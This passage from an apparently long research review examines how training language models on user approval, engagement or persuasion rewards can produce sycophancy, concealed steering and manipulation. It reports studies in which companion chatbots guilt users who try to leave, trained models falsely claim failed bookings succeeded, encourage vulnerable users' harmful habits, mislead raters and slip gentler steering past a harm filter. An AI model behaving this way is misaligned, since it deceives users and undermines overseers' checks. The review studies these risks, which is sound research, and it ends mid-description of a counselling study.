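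People may go along with a request because it appeals to something they care about more than their freedom at that moment. Knowles and Linn report that people who have been praised or have succeeded at a task are more likely to agree with an unrelated persuasive message, perhaps because they feel less need to be wary. A sycophantic assistant's frequent praise might therefore make users more open to its next recommendation. These experiments didn't involve chatbots, but they suggest that flattery could help change people's opinions as well as leave them in place.

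A related trick is to treat the person as an expert, so that they have to give up the compliment if they disagree. A car salesman might tell a reluctant customer, "You drive for a living, so you know what an advantage these brakes are."

Humour is less reliable. *Two Sides of the Same Quip* (2025) reports an experiment with 190 people in the United States who were not fully vaccinated against COVID-19. They read a post that appeared to come from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Some versions joked that anyone who had survived an arcade ball pit as a child need not worry about what was in the vaccine. People who found the post funnier felt less reactance. But the joke also increased reactance regardless of how funny people found it, and this increase was nearly twice as large as the reduction. The joke also didn't make forceful wording feel less threatening. The researchers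 suspect that it made the agency seem flippant and disrespectful towards people with doubts.

The evidence for arousing curiosity is better. In a 1994 experiment, student panhandlers got money from 44% of people when they asked for "some change", 64% when they asked for a quarter, and 75% when they asked for 37 cents. Researchers call this the pique technique because an odd request makes people wonder about the reason for it. *A meta-analysis of the pique technique of compliance* combined 17 comparisons and found a correlation of .27 between using the technique and compliance. The technique worked better for smaller amounts and in France. Knowles and Linn classify the 37-cent request as a confusion technique, so arousing curiosity and disrupting thought aren't clearly distinct.

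### When users say goodbye to companion apps

*Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) provides the most detailed evidence on a chatbot using curiosity. AI companions are chatbots marketed as friends, partners or sources of emotional support, and most of the apps earn more when people use them for longer. The researchers first checked how often people say goodbye to chatbots. They studied three datasets and found farewells in 11.5% to 23.2% of conversations, depending on the dataset. People who had exchanged more messages were more likely to say goodbye. A farewell signals to the app that the user is about to leave.

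The researchers then audited six popular apps, collecting 200 replies to farewells from each. GPT-4o played the user for four exchanges, and the researchers then sent a stock goodbye such as "I think I'll log off now." But the abstract calls the goodbyes "real farewells", and Harvard Gazette's *‘I exist solely for you, remember?’* (2025) describes conversations in which users announced that they were leaving. Although the replies came from the real apps, they can't show how an app treats someone who has used it for months.

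Two of the researchers judged whether each reply was emotionally manipulative, and their agreement was very high. In the five commercial apps, 374 of 1,000 replies (37.4%) were manipulative. The share ranged from 13.5% for Chai to 59% for PolyBuzz. The sixth app, Flourish, produced no manipulative replies, so a companion app doesn't have to behave this way. Flourish focuses on well-being and belongs to a public benefit corporation, a type of company with a stated social purpose.

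The audit by De Freitas and colleagues can't establish whether the commercial apps' clinginess came from training, developers' instructions or something else. On three of the apps, the researchers chatted with popular characters, so some of the clinginess may have been part of a role.

Next, the researchers tested whether such replies keep people talking. In an experiment, 1,161 adults chatted for 15 minutes with a GPT-4 companion called Jessie, then sent a farewell. Jessie answered with a neutral goodbye or one of five manipulative replies from the audit. Participants could then leave or stay for up to ten more minutes. They didn't know that the researchers would pay them for the extra time.

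In a later experiment, 1,137 other people read one reply of the same kind and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app and to warn others about it. The table combines the audit with both experiments, and its last two columns are averages out of 100.

| Reply to a goodbye | Share of manipulative replies in the audit | Further messages sent | Intention to quit | Intention to warn others |
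|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral goodbye | – | 0.23 | 46 | 35 |
| Hook: "before you go, I want to say one more thing" | 16% | 3.60 | 43 | 36 |
| Restraint: grabs the user's arm and says they are not going | 13% | 1.59 | 74 | 67 |
| Pressure: complains of not getting an answer | 20% | 1.46 | 60 | 52 |
| Too soon: "You're leaving already?" | 34% | 0.98 | 48 | 39 |
| Neediness: "I exist solely for you, remember?" | 21% | 0.93 | 70 | 62 |

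(The remaining 3% of manipulative replies in the audit simply ignored the goodbye.)

All five replies kept people in the conversation longer than the neutral one, and the hook worked best. People who got the hook sent almost 16 times as many messages as the control group and stayed for 98 seconds instead of 16. The reply's design explains part of this, since Jessie couldn't say the "one more thing" until the participant answered, but that would account for only one or two messages. The hook was not the tactic the apps used most, which is weak evidence that nobody had tuned them purely to maximise replies.

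In a second experiment, with 1,160 people chosen to represent the US population, the hook worked equally well after five and 15 minutes of conversation with Jessie. People stayed because they wanted to know what Jessie would say. The hook made them more curious (68 out of 100, against about 51 for a neutral goodbye) but didn't change how much they expected to enjoy carrying on.

Politeness also kept people talking. The researchers read 250 of the conversations that continued after a manipulative reply. Participants said again that they were leaving in 75% of them and replied courteously in 43%. Even after Jessie grabbed them by the arm, some offered to come back later, one of them "after 8:00 pm EST". *When Users Say 'Goodbye' to AI* (Karpas, 2026) places companions in a line of machines that prompt people to respond to their needs, going back to the Tamagotchi virtual pet.

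#### Anger can also keep people talking

Reactance might make people leave in the long run, but De Freitas and colleagues found that anger helped to explain why people sent more messages and wrote more words after all five manipulative replies. It did not explain why they stayed longer. Some stayed briefly to tell the chatbot off, with messages such as "You can't stop me" and "Are you threatening me?" People who got the restraint reply wrote about ten words per message on average, compared with about five for those who got the hook.

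Reactance can therefore produce engagement as well as end it. A company that measures success by counting messages would count an angry reply as a success. However, the researchers measured anger but not perceived freedom threat or counterarguing, so they can't be sure that the anger was reactance. They also asked about anger after the conversation had ended, by which time the argument itself might have made people angrier.

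#### People noticed the hook but did not punish it

Participants who read the coercive or needy replies were much more likely to say they would quit the app and warn others, and more inclined to think the company deserved to be sued. The hook had no significant effect on any of these ratings, though intention to quit was slightly lower than after a neutral goodbye.

Participants rated all five replies, including the hook, as more manipulative than the neutral one. They had some persuasion knowledge but didn't act on it, much like the students who saw through a shop's flattery and still liked it more. De Freitas and colleagues suggest that a friendly tone can offset a manipulative purpose. If so, teaching people to recognise such tactics may not be enough to make them resist.

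The comparison may make the hook look slightly better than it is. The researchers had used a warm goodbye with Jessie, but in this experiment they used a curt "Okay. That's all for now", which may itself have put some people off. Participants also read the hook only once and never found out what the "one more thing" was. People might be less forgiving if the app used the hook every night and had nothing to tell them.

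## Why might training teach a model to avoid reactance?

Preference training could teach a model to influence users without triggering reactance, even if nobody intends it. A user who feels pushed may rate the answer poorly, argue with it, or leave. If training penalizes answers that get any of these reactions, the model becomes less likely to write similar answers and more likely to write ones that score better. Those answers could take any of the four routes around reactance, from giving the user a real choice to hiding the influence, and a thumbs-up doesn't show which route an answer took.

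Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out the mathematics of this kind of selection. In the standard version of RLHF, training raises the reward while keeping the model fairly close to its starting point. If it works perfectly, the new probability of each answer is proportional to the old one times an exponential factor:

P(after) ∝ P(before) × e^(β × reward)

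Here β measures how hard the developer trains the model. Training makes answers with higher rewards more likely relative to the others, and more so when β is larger.

Shapira and colleagues proved that a behaviour becomes more common exactly when it is positively correlated with this factor among the answers the starting model would give. If training changes the model only slightly, the behaviour spreads when answers that show it get higher rewards on average than answers that don't. They studied sycophancy, but the proof applies to any behaviour that someone can score. So training makes pushy answers rarer if they get lower rewards, and makes concealed steering more common if it gets higher rewards, whatever the reason.

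How much training changes a behaviour also depends on how often the starting model shows it. If a share p of the model's answers show the behaviour, the change is proportional to p(1 − p), so training can't amplify concealment in a model that never conceals its aims (p = 0).

To test the theory, the researchers took factual questions to which the user had suggested a wrong answer. For each question, a model wrote 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected them, and public reward models scored them all. Agreement scored higher on average for 30% to 40% of the questions. On those questions, a model became more sycophantic when the researchers let it write several replies and kept only the highest-scoring one. The same procedure made it more truthful on the other questions, where corrections scored higher.

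### Do people mark down answers that push them?

The argument assumes that people give lower ratings to answers that make them feel pushed. Cox and colleagues found that a chatbot's blunt instructions made people angrier than its polite suggestions did, but participants didn't give the chatbot's messages a thumbs-up or thumbs-down.

Refusals are more relevant, because a refusal also stops people from getting something they wanted. In *Let Them Down Easy!*, Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025) asked 480 people to rate a chatbot's replies to requests that might be harmful, while imagining that they had either an innocent or a malicious reason for asking. People minded flat refusals, such as "I can't answer that", most. They minded "partial compliance" least, which is a vague reply that seems cooperative but leaves out the useful details and never admits to refusing. It lowered their ratings less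 than half as much as a flat refusal did. They may have preferred it for the general information it contained, but they may also have preferred it because they didn't recognise it as a refusal.

The reward models that Zheng and colleagues tested ranked refusals differently. They often ranked partial compliance as the worst kind of refusal, and several ranked flat refusal first when the user had a malicious reason for asking. Training on their scores would teach a model to refuse openly.

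Many models refuse openly. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) found that 70% of refusals gave an ethical reason, 23% gave no reason, and few contained apologies or hedges. Claude Opus 4.6 gave an ethical reason 92% of the time. Telling people that their request is unethical is likely to annoy them, so these models have not learned to minimise reactance in all situations.

One likely explanation is that developers train refusals with separate safety rewards, which don't depend on whether the user is pleased. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta trained a reward model to predict which of its chatbot's replies users would mark with a heart. The reward model gave low scores to some correct refusals because users rarely put a heart on a refusal. Meta relied on a separate safety reward to counteract this.

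### Approval, compliance and engagement

Developers can reward a model for three things that people often confuse: users approving of its answers, following its recommendations, and continuing to use it.

Training a model to win users' approval favours agreeing with them, which removes the need to persuade them. For example, the easiest way to please someone who wants to stop taking their blood-pressure tablets is to agree with them.

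Rewarding a model when users comply with its suggestions favours persuading them without provoking resistance. Simply agreeing with users doesn't earn this reward, because it leaves their plans unchanged. Thumbs-up ratings don't measure compliance, but developers could count purchases for a sales bot or refilled prescriptions for a health app.

Engagement is less predictably related to reactance, because an angry user may leave or stay to argue. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll et al., 2023) compared the first ten posts that Twitter's algorithm chose for each of 806 users with the ten most recent posts from accounts the user followed. The algorithm, which predicted reactions such as replies and reposts, chose posts that made readers angrier than the chronological ones did, by 0.27 standard deviations overall and 0.37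 for political posts. Readers also said they valued the algorithm's political posts less than the chronological ones, although Twitter's own tests had found that the algorithm increased time spent on the site.

An engagement objective can reward anger that an approval objective would penalise. The evidence from Twitter doesn't establish that an assistant would learn to provoke people, because Twitter's algorithm chose among posts that people had already written, whereas an assistant writes its own replies. But De Freitas and colleagues found that anger led users of a companion chatbot to send more messages.

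Approval and engagement can also conflict in the opposite direction. Users of Meta's chatbot often gave a heart as they were leaving, and training on hearts taught the model to try to end conversations sooner, which is a problem for a developer who wants longer ones. The model asked about half as many follow-up questions as before. In the version that Meta trained most heavily on hearts, 2.8% of replies contained the word "bye", up from 0.7%.

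Both kinds of signal give more weight to people who react more. *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (2025) reports experiments in which a personalised news ranking that rewarded engagement raised clicks on extreme content by about 20%. People with extreme views were more active, so they had more influence over what others saw. Feedback on assistants may be skewed in the same way. Only about 0.1% of the messages from Meta's chatbot got a heart, so the users who do react have a large influence on the training.

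### A worked example

Suppose an assistant can answer the user with the tablets in four ways. It can order them to keep taking the tablets, give them candid reasons and a real choice, agree that they should stop, or secretly steer them towards continuing. The chances in this table are illustrative, and nobody has measured them.

| Answer | Chance of approval | Chance of changing the user's plan | Average of the two |
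|---|---|---|---|
| Order | .35 | .20 | .275 |
| Candid reasons with a real choice | .60 | .40 | .50 |
| Agreement | .80 | .02 | .41 |
| Concealed steering | .70 | .50 | .60 |

Training that rewards only approval selects agreement. Once compliance makes up more than about 17% of the reward, training selects concealed steering instead. No mix of the two rewards selects the candid answer, because concealed steering scores higher on both approval and compliance.

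Suppose users learn what the assistant was trying to do before they rate it or decide about the tablets. The scores for concealed steering might then fall to .20 for approval and .25 for changing the plan. If the other figures stay the same, the candid answer scores highest under compliance alone (.40) and under the equal mix (.50). Agreement still scores highest under approval alone, because telling users about hidden persuasion doesn't make them prefer an unwelcome answer to a welcome one.

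These results depend on the guess that concealed steering persuades better than candour. If their chances of changing the plan were swapped, the candid answer would score higher than steering on compliance alone and tie with it under the equal mix, even without disclosure.

They also describe where training is heading, and training may stop far short of that point. Suppose the starting model gives the candid answer 49% of the time, the order 30%, agreement 20% and concealed steering 1%. If the reward is the equal mix without disclosure, the formula above gives about 4% for concealed steering and 78% for the candid answer when β is 10. When β is 40, concealed steering reaches about 52% and overtakes the candid answer. A developer who trained only lightly could therefore see the model become more honest overall and miss the growth of a rare behaviour that would dominate under harder training.

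### Changing what the user wants

The example treats the user's preferences as fixed. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies what happens if the system can change them. In one of the paper's examples, a system can expose a man called Bob to conspiracy theories. Bob dislikes the first exposure and scores it at −100, but it makes him a believer, and he scores each later exposure at +100. If the system maximises the sum of the scores Bob gives at each step, converting him increases the total over three or more steps.

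Bob ends up satisfied, so asking him at the end whether he approves would not reveal a problem. Carroll and colleagues argue that standard RLHF is similar, because people judge an answer after it has already affected them. If so, influencing Bob can increase the system's reward even if it optimizes only one step ahead.

In another of their examples, which is closer to the user with the tablets, Alice asks her assistant to help her eat more healthily. But the developers trained it to maximise her future satisfaction, and it learned that soothing her worries about her health works better than encouraging her to eat well. An assistant could similarly make the user with the tablets less worried about their blood pressure, and then get a high rating for agreeing that they can stop taking the tablets.

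An assistant that aimed for compliance might make the user care less about deciding for themselves. Reactance grows with the importance of the freedom, so a user who no longer minded who decided would feel little reactance, even if the assistant didn't soften its wording. This is an inference from Brehm's theory, since Carroll and colleagues did not study reactance.

Changing people's preferences isn't always bad, as therapy and education often aim to do it, but it is hard to specify which changes are acceptable. Carroll and colleagues compared eight possible objectives and found that each one either could allow undesirable influence or was so cautious that doing nothing was sometimes the only acceptable option.

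Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, trace the problem to developers specifying what a system should achieve but not how. For example, developers might score a news recommender on how well it predicts clicks. It can improve its score by making better predictions or by making its users more predictable, and the score doesn't distinguish between the two. The paper calls an incentive hidden if a behaviour would raise the score but the training method doesn't lead the system to learn it.

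In one experiment, researchers built a game in which an agent always earned more on the current turn by defecting, but cooperating raised its reward on the next turn. Agents that learned only from the current turn's reward almost always defected, as the researchers intended. The researchers then trained many agents side by side and repeatedly replaced the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. In large groups, the agents often learned to cooperate, giving up reward now for more later, although the researchers had not changed the game's rewards.

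In a simulation of news recommendation, the same kind of selection made the recommender more accurate but also changed the simulated users' interests faster and further. The researchers had built the simulation to allow such changes, so it shows only that selection between systems can exploit them.

Companies also select between systems when they test several versions of a model and keep the one users like best. OpenAI tested its sycophantic GPT-4o update on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI launched it anyway because of the users' response. This selection is much weaker than in the experiments, because a company compares far fewer versions than the algorithm did. But later effects on users could still influence which model a company keeps, even if each model is trained only on its current reply.

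### Objections

Paid raters do much of the rating in preference training, and they are not the people the assistant is trying to persuade. A rater who compares two replies about a patient's tablets has nothing to give up and little reason to feel reactance, and can't see whether the patient kept taking them. The argument that training teaches a model to avoid reactance is therefore much weaker for models that learn only from paid raters. These models may still learn sycophancy, because a rater may favour the reply that seems more supportive, even without sharing the user's belief.

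It also doesn't apply to training on user feedback. Han and colleagues were concerned that paid raters may not represent users, so they trained models on users' heart reactions. The model trained most heavily on hearts got 28% more of them than the baseline in a live test. They chose hearts partly because people who gave more of them early on were more likely to still be using the chatbot in their second week. Each increase of ten percentage points in thumbs-down ratings was associated with 7% lower odds of staying. A company could therefore have a commercial reason to train against whatever annoys people. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that sycophancy will be worse when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answer, but they have not tested this.

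Although training usually looks only a turn or two ahead, a model could still learn concealed steering about the tablets, because that could take a single reply. The short horizon may prevent it from learning to change someone's values gradually. But some harmful influence is rewarded more in the short run. Carroll and colleagues give the example of clickbait, which gets a click now but makes users trust the recommender less later, so a system that looked further ahead would avoid it.

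After problems with its GPT-4o update, OpenAI said it would weigh users' long-term satisfaction heavily. That should reduce flattery that people come to regret. But Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, point out that optimizing over a longer period also gives a system more opportunities to manipulate people. For example, a recommender can't addict someone in one step, but it might over many. The paper adds that a system may never act on an incentive to manipulate, for instance because its training was too short or its data too limited.

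Users might also punish manipulation, as they do in the version of the example where they learn the assistant's aim. But they can do so only if they notice it before they rate the answer, so training would reduce clumsy manipulation but not the subtle kind. Some users may not object even to manipulation they recognise, as with the companion chatbot's "one more thing". A small number of such users may be enough to affect training. In simulations, *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) found that models could learn to single out a small, easily swayed minority.

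Finally, a model that arouses less reactance may just be more polite. Meta's heart-trained model became more cheerful and used more exclamation marks, and Han and colleagues think it was mainly the tone that changed. They report no sign that the model had learned to steer people covertly. In the worked example, too, replacing the order with candid reasons raises both approval and compliance by respecting the user's choice. Selection against pushy answers would reduce reactance whether a model had learned to be considerate or to hide what it was doing, so a fall in reactance doesn't show which it learned.

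## What happens when models are trained on approval or persuasion?

When researchers train a language model on users' approval, it can learn to lie to them and encourage them to do harmful things, at least if the users are simulated. The closest experiment is by Williams and colleagues, who started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model that Meta had already trained to behave safely. They used four settings:

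- Therapy: the user describes a temptation, such as drinking, theft or violence, and wants encouragement.
- Booking: the user wants a flight, hotel, restaurant or event ticket, but the booking tool returns an error that the user can't see.
- Advice: the user is unsure whether to do something risky for the first time, such as gambling or neglecting their medication.
- Politics: the user asks a question that gives away their political views.

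Another language model played the user and rated the replies from 1 to 10. The researchers counted the best-rated sixteenth of conversations as a thumbs-up and the worst-rated sixteenth as a thumbs-down. They trained the assistant on both groups, collected new conversations with the updated version, and repeated the process until ratings stopped rising.

Harmful behaviour appeared or grew within a few rounds. In the therapy setting, a pharmacist with a gambling habit was thinking of selling her pharmacy's medicines to pay for lottery tickets. The trained model called the plan clever and told her how to hide it. In the booking setting, the model claimed the booking had gone through, questioned whether the user should book at all, or kept asking for details as if nothing had failed. In the advice setting, it left out the drawbacks of the risky choice, and simulated users became much more likely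 to make that choice. In the politics setting, it agreed with even the most extreme views.

The therapy and politics results show sycophancy, because the model told users what they already wanted to hear. The other two settings are more relevant to persuasion, because the model changed what users planned or believed. But the researchers designed the advice setting to reward this, since users who took the risk had a good experience and then gave higher ratings. They call this design unrealistic. They also found harmful behaviour in Google's Gemma-2 models, the largest of which has 27 billion parameters, so it was not limited to one small model.

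### Singling out the users who reward it

In these first experiments, every user gave feedback that rewarded harmful replies. Williams and colleagues then changed the therapy setting so that most users rewarded good advice. Even when only 2% of users rewarded harmful replies, the model learned to encourage those users' bad habits while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

The background notes described the vulnerable users as gullible or dependent on the chatbot, which made them easier for the model to identify. In a follow-up, the only clue was a favourite colour, red for vulnerable users and blue for the others, and the model learned to target the vulnerable users even faster. In another, both groups had identical notes and opening messages, so the model had to tell them apart from the conversation. It made more mistakes, but 75% of conversations with vulnerable users turned harmful,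 compared with 20% of those with other users. Half of the users in these follow-ups were vulnerable, so the follow-ups don't show that a model could find a 2% minority without clear clues.

A model might learn in the same way to identify people with low trait reactance and put more pressure on them than on others. This is speculation, because the simulated users differed in how easily the chatbot could convince them, not in how much they minded pressure.

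The researchers also let one of the trained models write out its reasoning before it replied. The model almost always justified harmful advice as good for the user. Such reasoning may not reveal why a model gives an answer, but a developer who read it for signs of bad intent could easily have missed the problem.

### When a filter catches the lies

To prevent the harm, Williams and colleagues removed conversations that GPT-4o-mini rated as harmful from the training data. In the booking setting, this stopped the model from learning to lie that bookings had succeeded. Instead, it learned to talk users out of booking, for example by asking whether they were sure they wanted to go to New York in this weather.

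The judge had trouble detecting the gentler steering, even though its input showed that the booking had failed and its instructions described hiding errors as deception. The set-up may have encouraged this tactic, because the tool's error message also included an instruction not to suggest booking after an error.

A user's reactance could affect training much as this judge did, removing noticeable pressure but leaving unnoticed steering in place. In the booking setting, the model still had an incentive to avoid mentioning the error after the obvious tactic was penalised, so it found another way to do so.

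The comparison is imperfect. The judge checked for harm, whereas reactance is a response to pressure, so a user might resent a blunt warning that the judge would approve or enjoy a friendly lie that it would reject. The filter also usually only discarded bad conversations, while a thumbs-down trains the model away from them. The researchers tried using the rejected conversations as negative examples, but no version of the filter was clearly best. Most importantly, the ratings came from simulated users, who had no feelings to measure, so the experiment can't establish whether people would feel less reactance to the subtler steering.

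In the therapy and politics settings, the filter caught most of the openly harmful conversations, but the model learned harmful behaviour from the borderline ones that remained. Mixing in standard safety data did not help much either, even when it made up three quarters of the training data.

The researchers found no significant increase in harm when they trained models on conversations of up to ten turns instead of one or two, even though longer conversations in theory leave more room for manipulation. They attribute this to unstable training, so the result is only weak evidence that training on longer conversations is safe.

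### Do people reward agreement?

Simulated users can reward whatever their designers choose, so it matters what real people prefer. The best-known early evidence comes from *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023). They used people's choices between answers, which Anthropic had collected to train a helpful assistant, to estimate which features of an answer predicted that people would choose it. Matching the user's beliefs, biases and preferences was consistently one of the most predictive features. But people also tended to choose truthful answers, so the data rewarded both.

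However, agreement is often the right response, so a preference for agreeable answers may partly be a preference for correct ones. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) tried to separate the two preferences. It used an AI grader to score how strongly each answer validated the user and to judge whether the user's claim was valid. In tests, the grader matched human judgements about 92% of the time.

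The table shows the percentage-point gap between how often people preferred the more agreeable answer and how often they preferred the less agreeable one.

| Who chose between the answers | All claims | Valid factual claims | Invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crowdworkers (Anthropic's data) | +10.6 | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Visitors to a public comparison site (Chatbot Arena) | +8.6 | +14.2 | +23.4 |
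| Annotators in five countries (Community Alignment) | +1.5 | +4.1 | −2.3 |

In all three datasets, the two answers were most often equally agreeable. The overall preference for agreement is therefore modest, and much of it is for agreeing with claims that deserved agreement. This weakens the simple explanation that models flatter people because raters like flattery.

The exception is Chatbot Arena, where visitors strongly preferred agreement with invalid moral claims. Visitors vote on answers to their own prompts, so the result fits the conjecture by Shapira and colleagues that sycophancy is worse when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answer. But the three datasets differ in many other ways, including the prompts and the models that answered them. For example, high stakes were associated with a larger gap in Chatbot Arena (16.3 points, against 7.8 at low stakes) but a smaller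 one in Anthropic's data (2.9 against 12.5).

The preference for agreement was stronger when the user's message suggested that they weren't open to disagreement. This bears more directly on reactance, because it is what one would expect if people penalise answers that challenge someone who is already defensive. But nobody asked the raters how they felt, and they may have thought that arguing would be pointless.

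Even a small average preference can matter when optimisation is strong. Shapira and colleagues prove that the highest-scoring answers count for more as optimisation gets stronger. A few sycophantic answers with extremely high scores can therefore make sycophancy more common, even if correcting the user scores higher on average.

Agreement can also come from sources other than human approval. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small Llama model on the scores of an AI judge whose instructions emphasised values such as supportiveness and empathy, which they had picked because they were likely to increase inappropriate agreement. The model agreed inappropriately about 3 percentage points more often than one trained with a judge whose instructions played those values down. Across 14 models, putting a profile of the user directly before their question raised inappropriate agreement by about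 7 points without extra training.

### Did training teach models to mislead their raters?

A rater can also approve of an answer because it is convincing, whether or not it agrees with them. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) reported that preference training made wrong answers more convincing. They trained small models to answer questions about long stories and to write programs. People then had three minutes to judge each answer about a story, or ten minutes for each program.

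After training, people approved of the model's answers to story questions 6.0 or 9.4 percentage points more often, depending on the reward model. They approved of its programs 14.3 points more often. Correctness barely changed. On story questions the model got wrong both before and after training, the share of its answers people accepted rose from 41% to 65% with one reward model and from 47% to 70% with the other. The model had learned to invent or cherry-pick evidence. In the programming task, it wrote code that was harder to read but still passed the simple tests people tried.

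The result became a standard example of RLHF teaching deception by accident, but in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found serious problems in the code. The reward models never saw the stories, so they couldn't tell which answers were correct. The model in training saw only a short extract, which in about 86% to 88% of cases didn't contain enough information to answer the question. It therefore had little chance of learning to answer correctly, and could raise its score mainly by making its answers sound correct.

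When Chandna and colleagues supplied the full stories, used a newer model and made a few other changes, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%, and the reward no longer rose at the expense of correctness. They reran only one of the three set-ups and didn't repeat the tests with people. They don't dispute that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and Carroll also co-led the study of simulated users. But they argue that the experiment provides little evidence about how often ordinary training with paid raters has this effect.

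That objection seems right, but the flawed experiment may still be informative about cases where raters can't check the answer. Someone who rates advice about blood-pressure tablets usually can't know whether following it would prevent a stroke. If correctness can't affect the rating, training is more likely to favour answers that merely sound good.

### Rewarding persuasion

The experiments described so far rewarded approval. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) instead selected replies for persuasiveness, which is a compliance objective. Across three experiments, 76,977 adults in the UK talked to one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues. The researchers instructed the models to argue for a particular position, and participants rated their agreement with it on a 100-point scale before and after the conversation.

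The researchers trained a reward model on 56,283 conversations to predict how much a reply would change the participant's opinion. At each turn, a chatbot wrote at least 12 possible replies and sent the one with the highest predicted effect. This method selects among replies without changing the chatbot, but Shapira and colleagues show that it favours behaviour in much the same way as RLHF does.

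With two open Llama models, the method raised persuasion by 2.32 points and lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.22 percentage points. The smaller model's effect on opinions rose from about 6 points to about 9, about the same as that of an August 2024 version of GPT-4o. For models that companies had already trained extensively, the average gain was only 0.63 points. Training the Llama models to imitate 9,000 highly persuasive conversations did not significantly increase persuasion, but it made their claims more accurate.

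Much of the gain seems to have come from giving people more information. The reward model led the Llama models to make about one more checkable claim per conversation. Telling a chatbot to use facts and evidence worked better than telling it to be as persuasive as it could (10.6 points against 8.3). Deep canvassing, which relies on listening without judgement, did worse than the plain instruction to be persuasive. So did moral reframing, which presents an argument in terms of the listener's own values.

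This is evidence against the idea that rewarding persuasion mainly selects for gentle or hidden influence. If avoiding resistance had been the best way to change opinions, deep canvassing should have done well. But findings about opinions on national policy may not apply to personal decisions. A user may mind a lecture about taking their tablets more than one about the tax system, because whether to take them is the user's own choice.

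A stream of factual claims can also influence people without making them feel pushed, even when some are wrong. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that the most persuasive combination of model, instructions and training would shift opinions by 15.9 points. Conversations under those conditions contained about 22 checkable claims each, and 30% of the claims were inaccurate. But the falsehoods may be a by-product of making so many claims. When the researchers told the largest Llama model to make information up, its claims became less accurate but not significantly more persuasive.

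Ordinary training can also have a larger effect than deliberate training for persuasion. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, and the share of its claims that were accurate was 12.5 percentage points lower. The two versions differed only in OpenAI's later training. Outsiders can't inspect that training, so they can't tell whether user feedback contributed to these changes.

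Ju, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *On the Adaptive Psychological Persuasion of Large Language Models*, trained small models to choose between persuasive tactics such as flattery, scarcity and appeals to authority. The models had to convince another AI model of a false claim, for example that the writer Eugen Roth had worked in Paris rather than Munich. After training on which tactics had succeeded, they used a wider range of tactics without being told to and were generally more persuasive. This suggests that training on compliance can teach a model to suit its tactics to the case. But an AI listener presumably feels no threat to its freedom, so a tactic that would irritate people could still earn a high score.

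### The GPT-4o update and the protest over its removal

The clearest case outside the laboratory is the GPT-4o update of April 2025, in which OpenAI added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to its reward signals. OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April. By Sunday, it could see from early usage and feedback that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

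In its account, OpenAI admits that none of the checks a model had to pass before release tested for sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk for some time. The tests it did run mostly had good results. OpenAI expected the update to be fairly subtle, so it did not proactively announce it.

User feedback seems to have both contributed to the problem and helped reveal it. A thumbs-up quickly rates one reply, and a flattering reply may seem fine when seen only once. People may notice the pattern more easily over a weekend of use, especially when they can compare experiences. They could therefore start resisting flattery too late to affect the ratings the model learns from.

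The case is weaker evidence on whether training on approval teaches models to steer users covertly. In most of the behaviour OpenAI describes, the model pushed people further in a direction they were already going. OpenAI does not mention the model steering users towards something they had not wanted. The update also changed how the model used memory and fresher data, so the behaviour can't be attributed to the ratings alone.

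Just over three months later, on 6 and 7 August 2025, OpenAI made GPT-5 the default model in ChatGPT and removed GPT-4o for most users. Users resisted this change more forcefully. They began protesting within hours under the hashtag #Keep4o, and OpenAI brought GPT-4o back as an option within days.

*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 English-language posts from the protest. About 27% expressed emotional attachment to GPT-4o, and about 13% described relying on it for work or other practical purposes. Some people objected mainly to losing the choice. One wrote, "I want to be able to pick who I talk to", and another compared OpenAI to a tyrannical parent who snatches away a child's plate.

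The protest over GPT-4o looks like reactance, because people had a freedom, lost it without warning and fought to get it back. Lai concludes that the loss of choice was a key catalyst for the protest, but the evidence is a correlation between kinds of language in posts from only 381 accounts. Grief could also explain many of the posts, since some people described GPT-4o as a friend.

The protesters were resisting the company, not the assistant. Reactance can therefore lead people to defend their access to something that influences them, as well as to resist its influence. One user complained that GPT-5 ignored people's emotions and was "even daring to make demands", which suggests that a less demanding manner was part of what they missed. None of this shows that GPT-4o had manipulated anyone. OpenAI had withdrawn the April update long before the protest, and people also defend tools that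 serve them well.

### Has anyone measured reactance before and after training?

The most direct test would be to let people talk to a model before and after preference training, and measure their perceived freedom threat, anger and counterarguing each time. No published study seems to have done this.

The closest study is *Rolling With Resistance* (Chen, Shen and Tang, 2026), which trained models as counsellors but did not test them on clients. It uses motivational interviewing, a counselling style for people with mixed feelings about a change such as drinking less. When a client argues against changing, the counsellor should acknowledge their view and respect their choice without dropping the subject. A counsellor can fail by giving in or by arguing, and so can an assistant whose user wants to stop taking their tablets.

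Before training, the three small open models argued with or pressured the client in 24% to 60% of their replies and gave in in only 3% to 8.5%. The researchers then trained them on pairs of replies in which the rejected reply was confrontational. An AI judge compared the trained models with the originals without knowing which was which.

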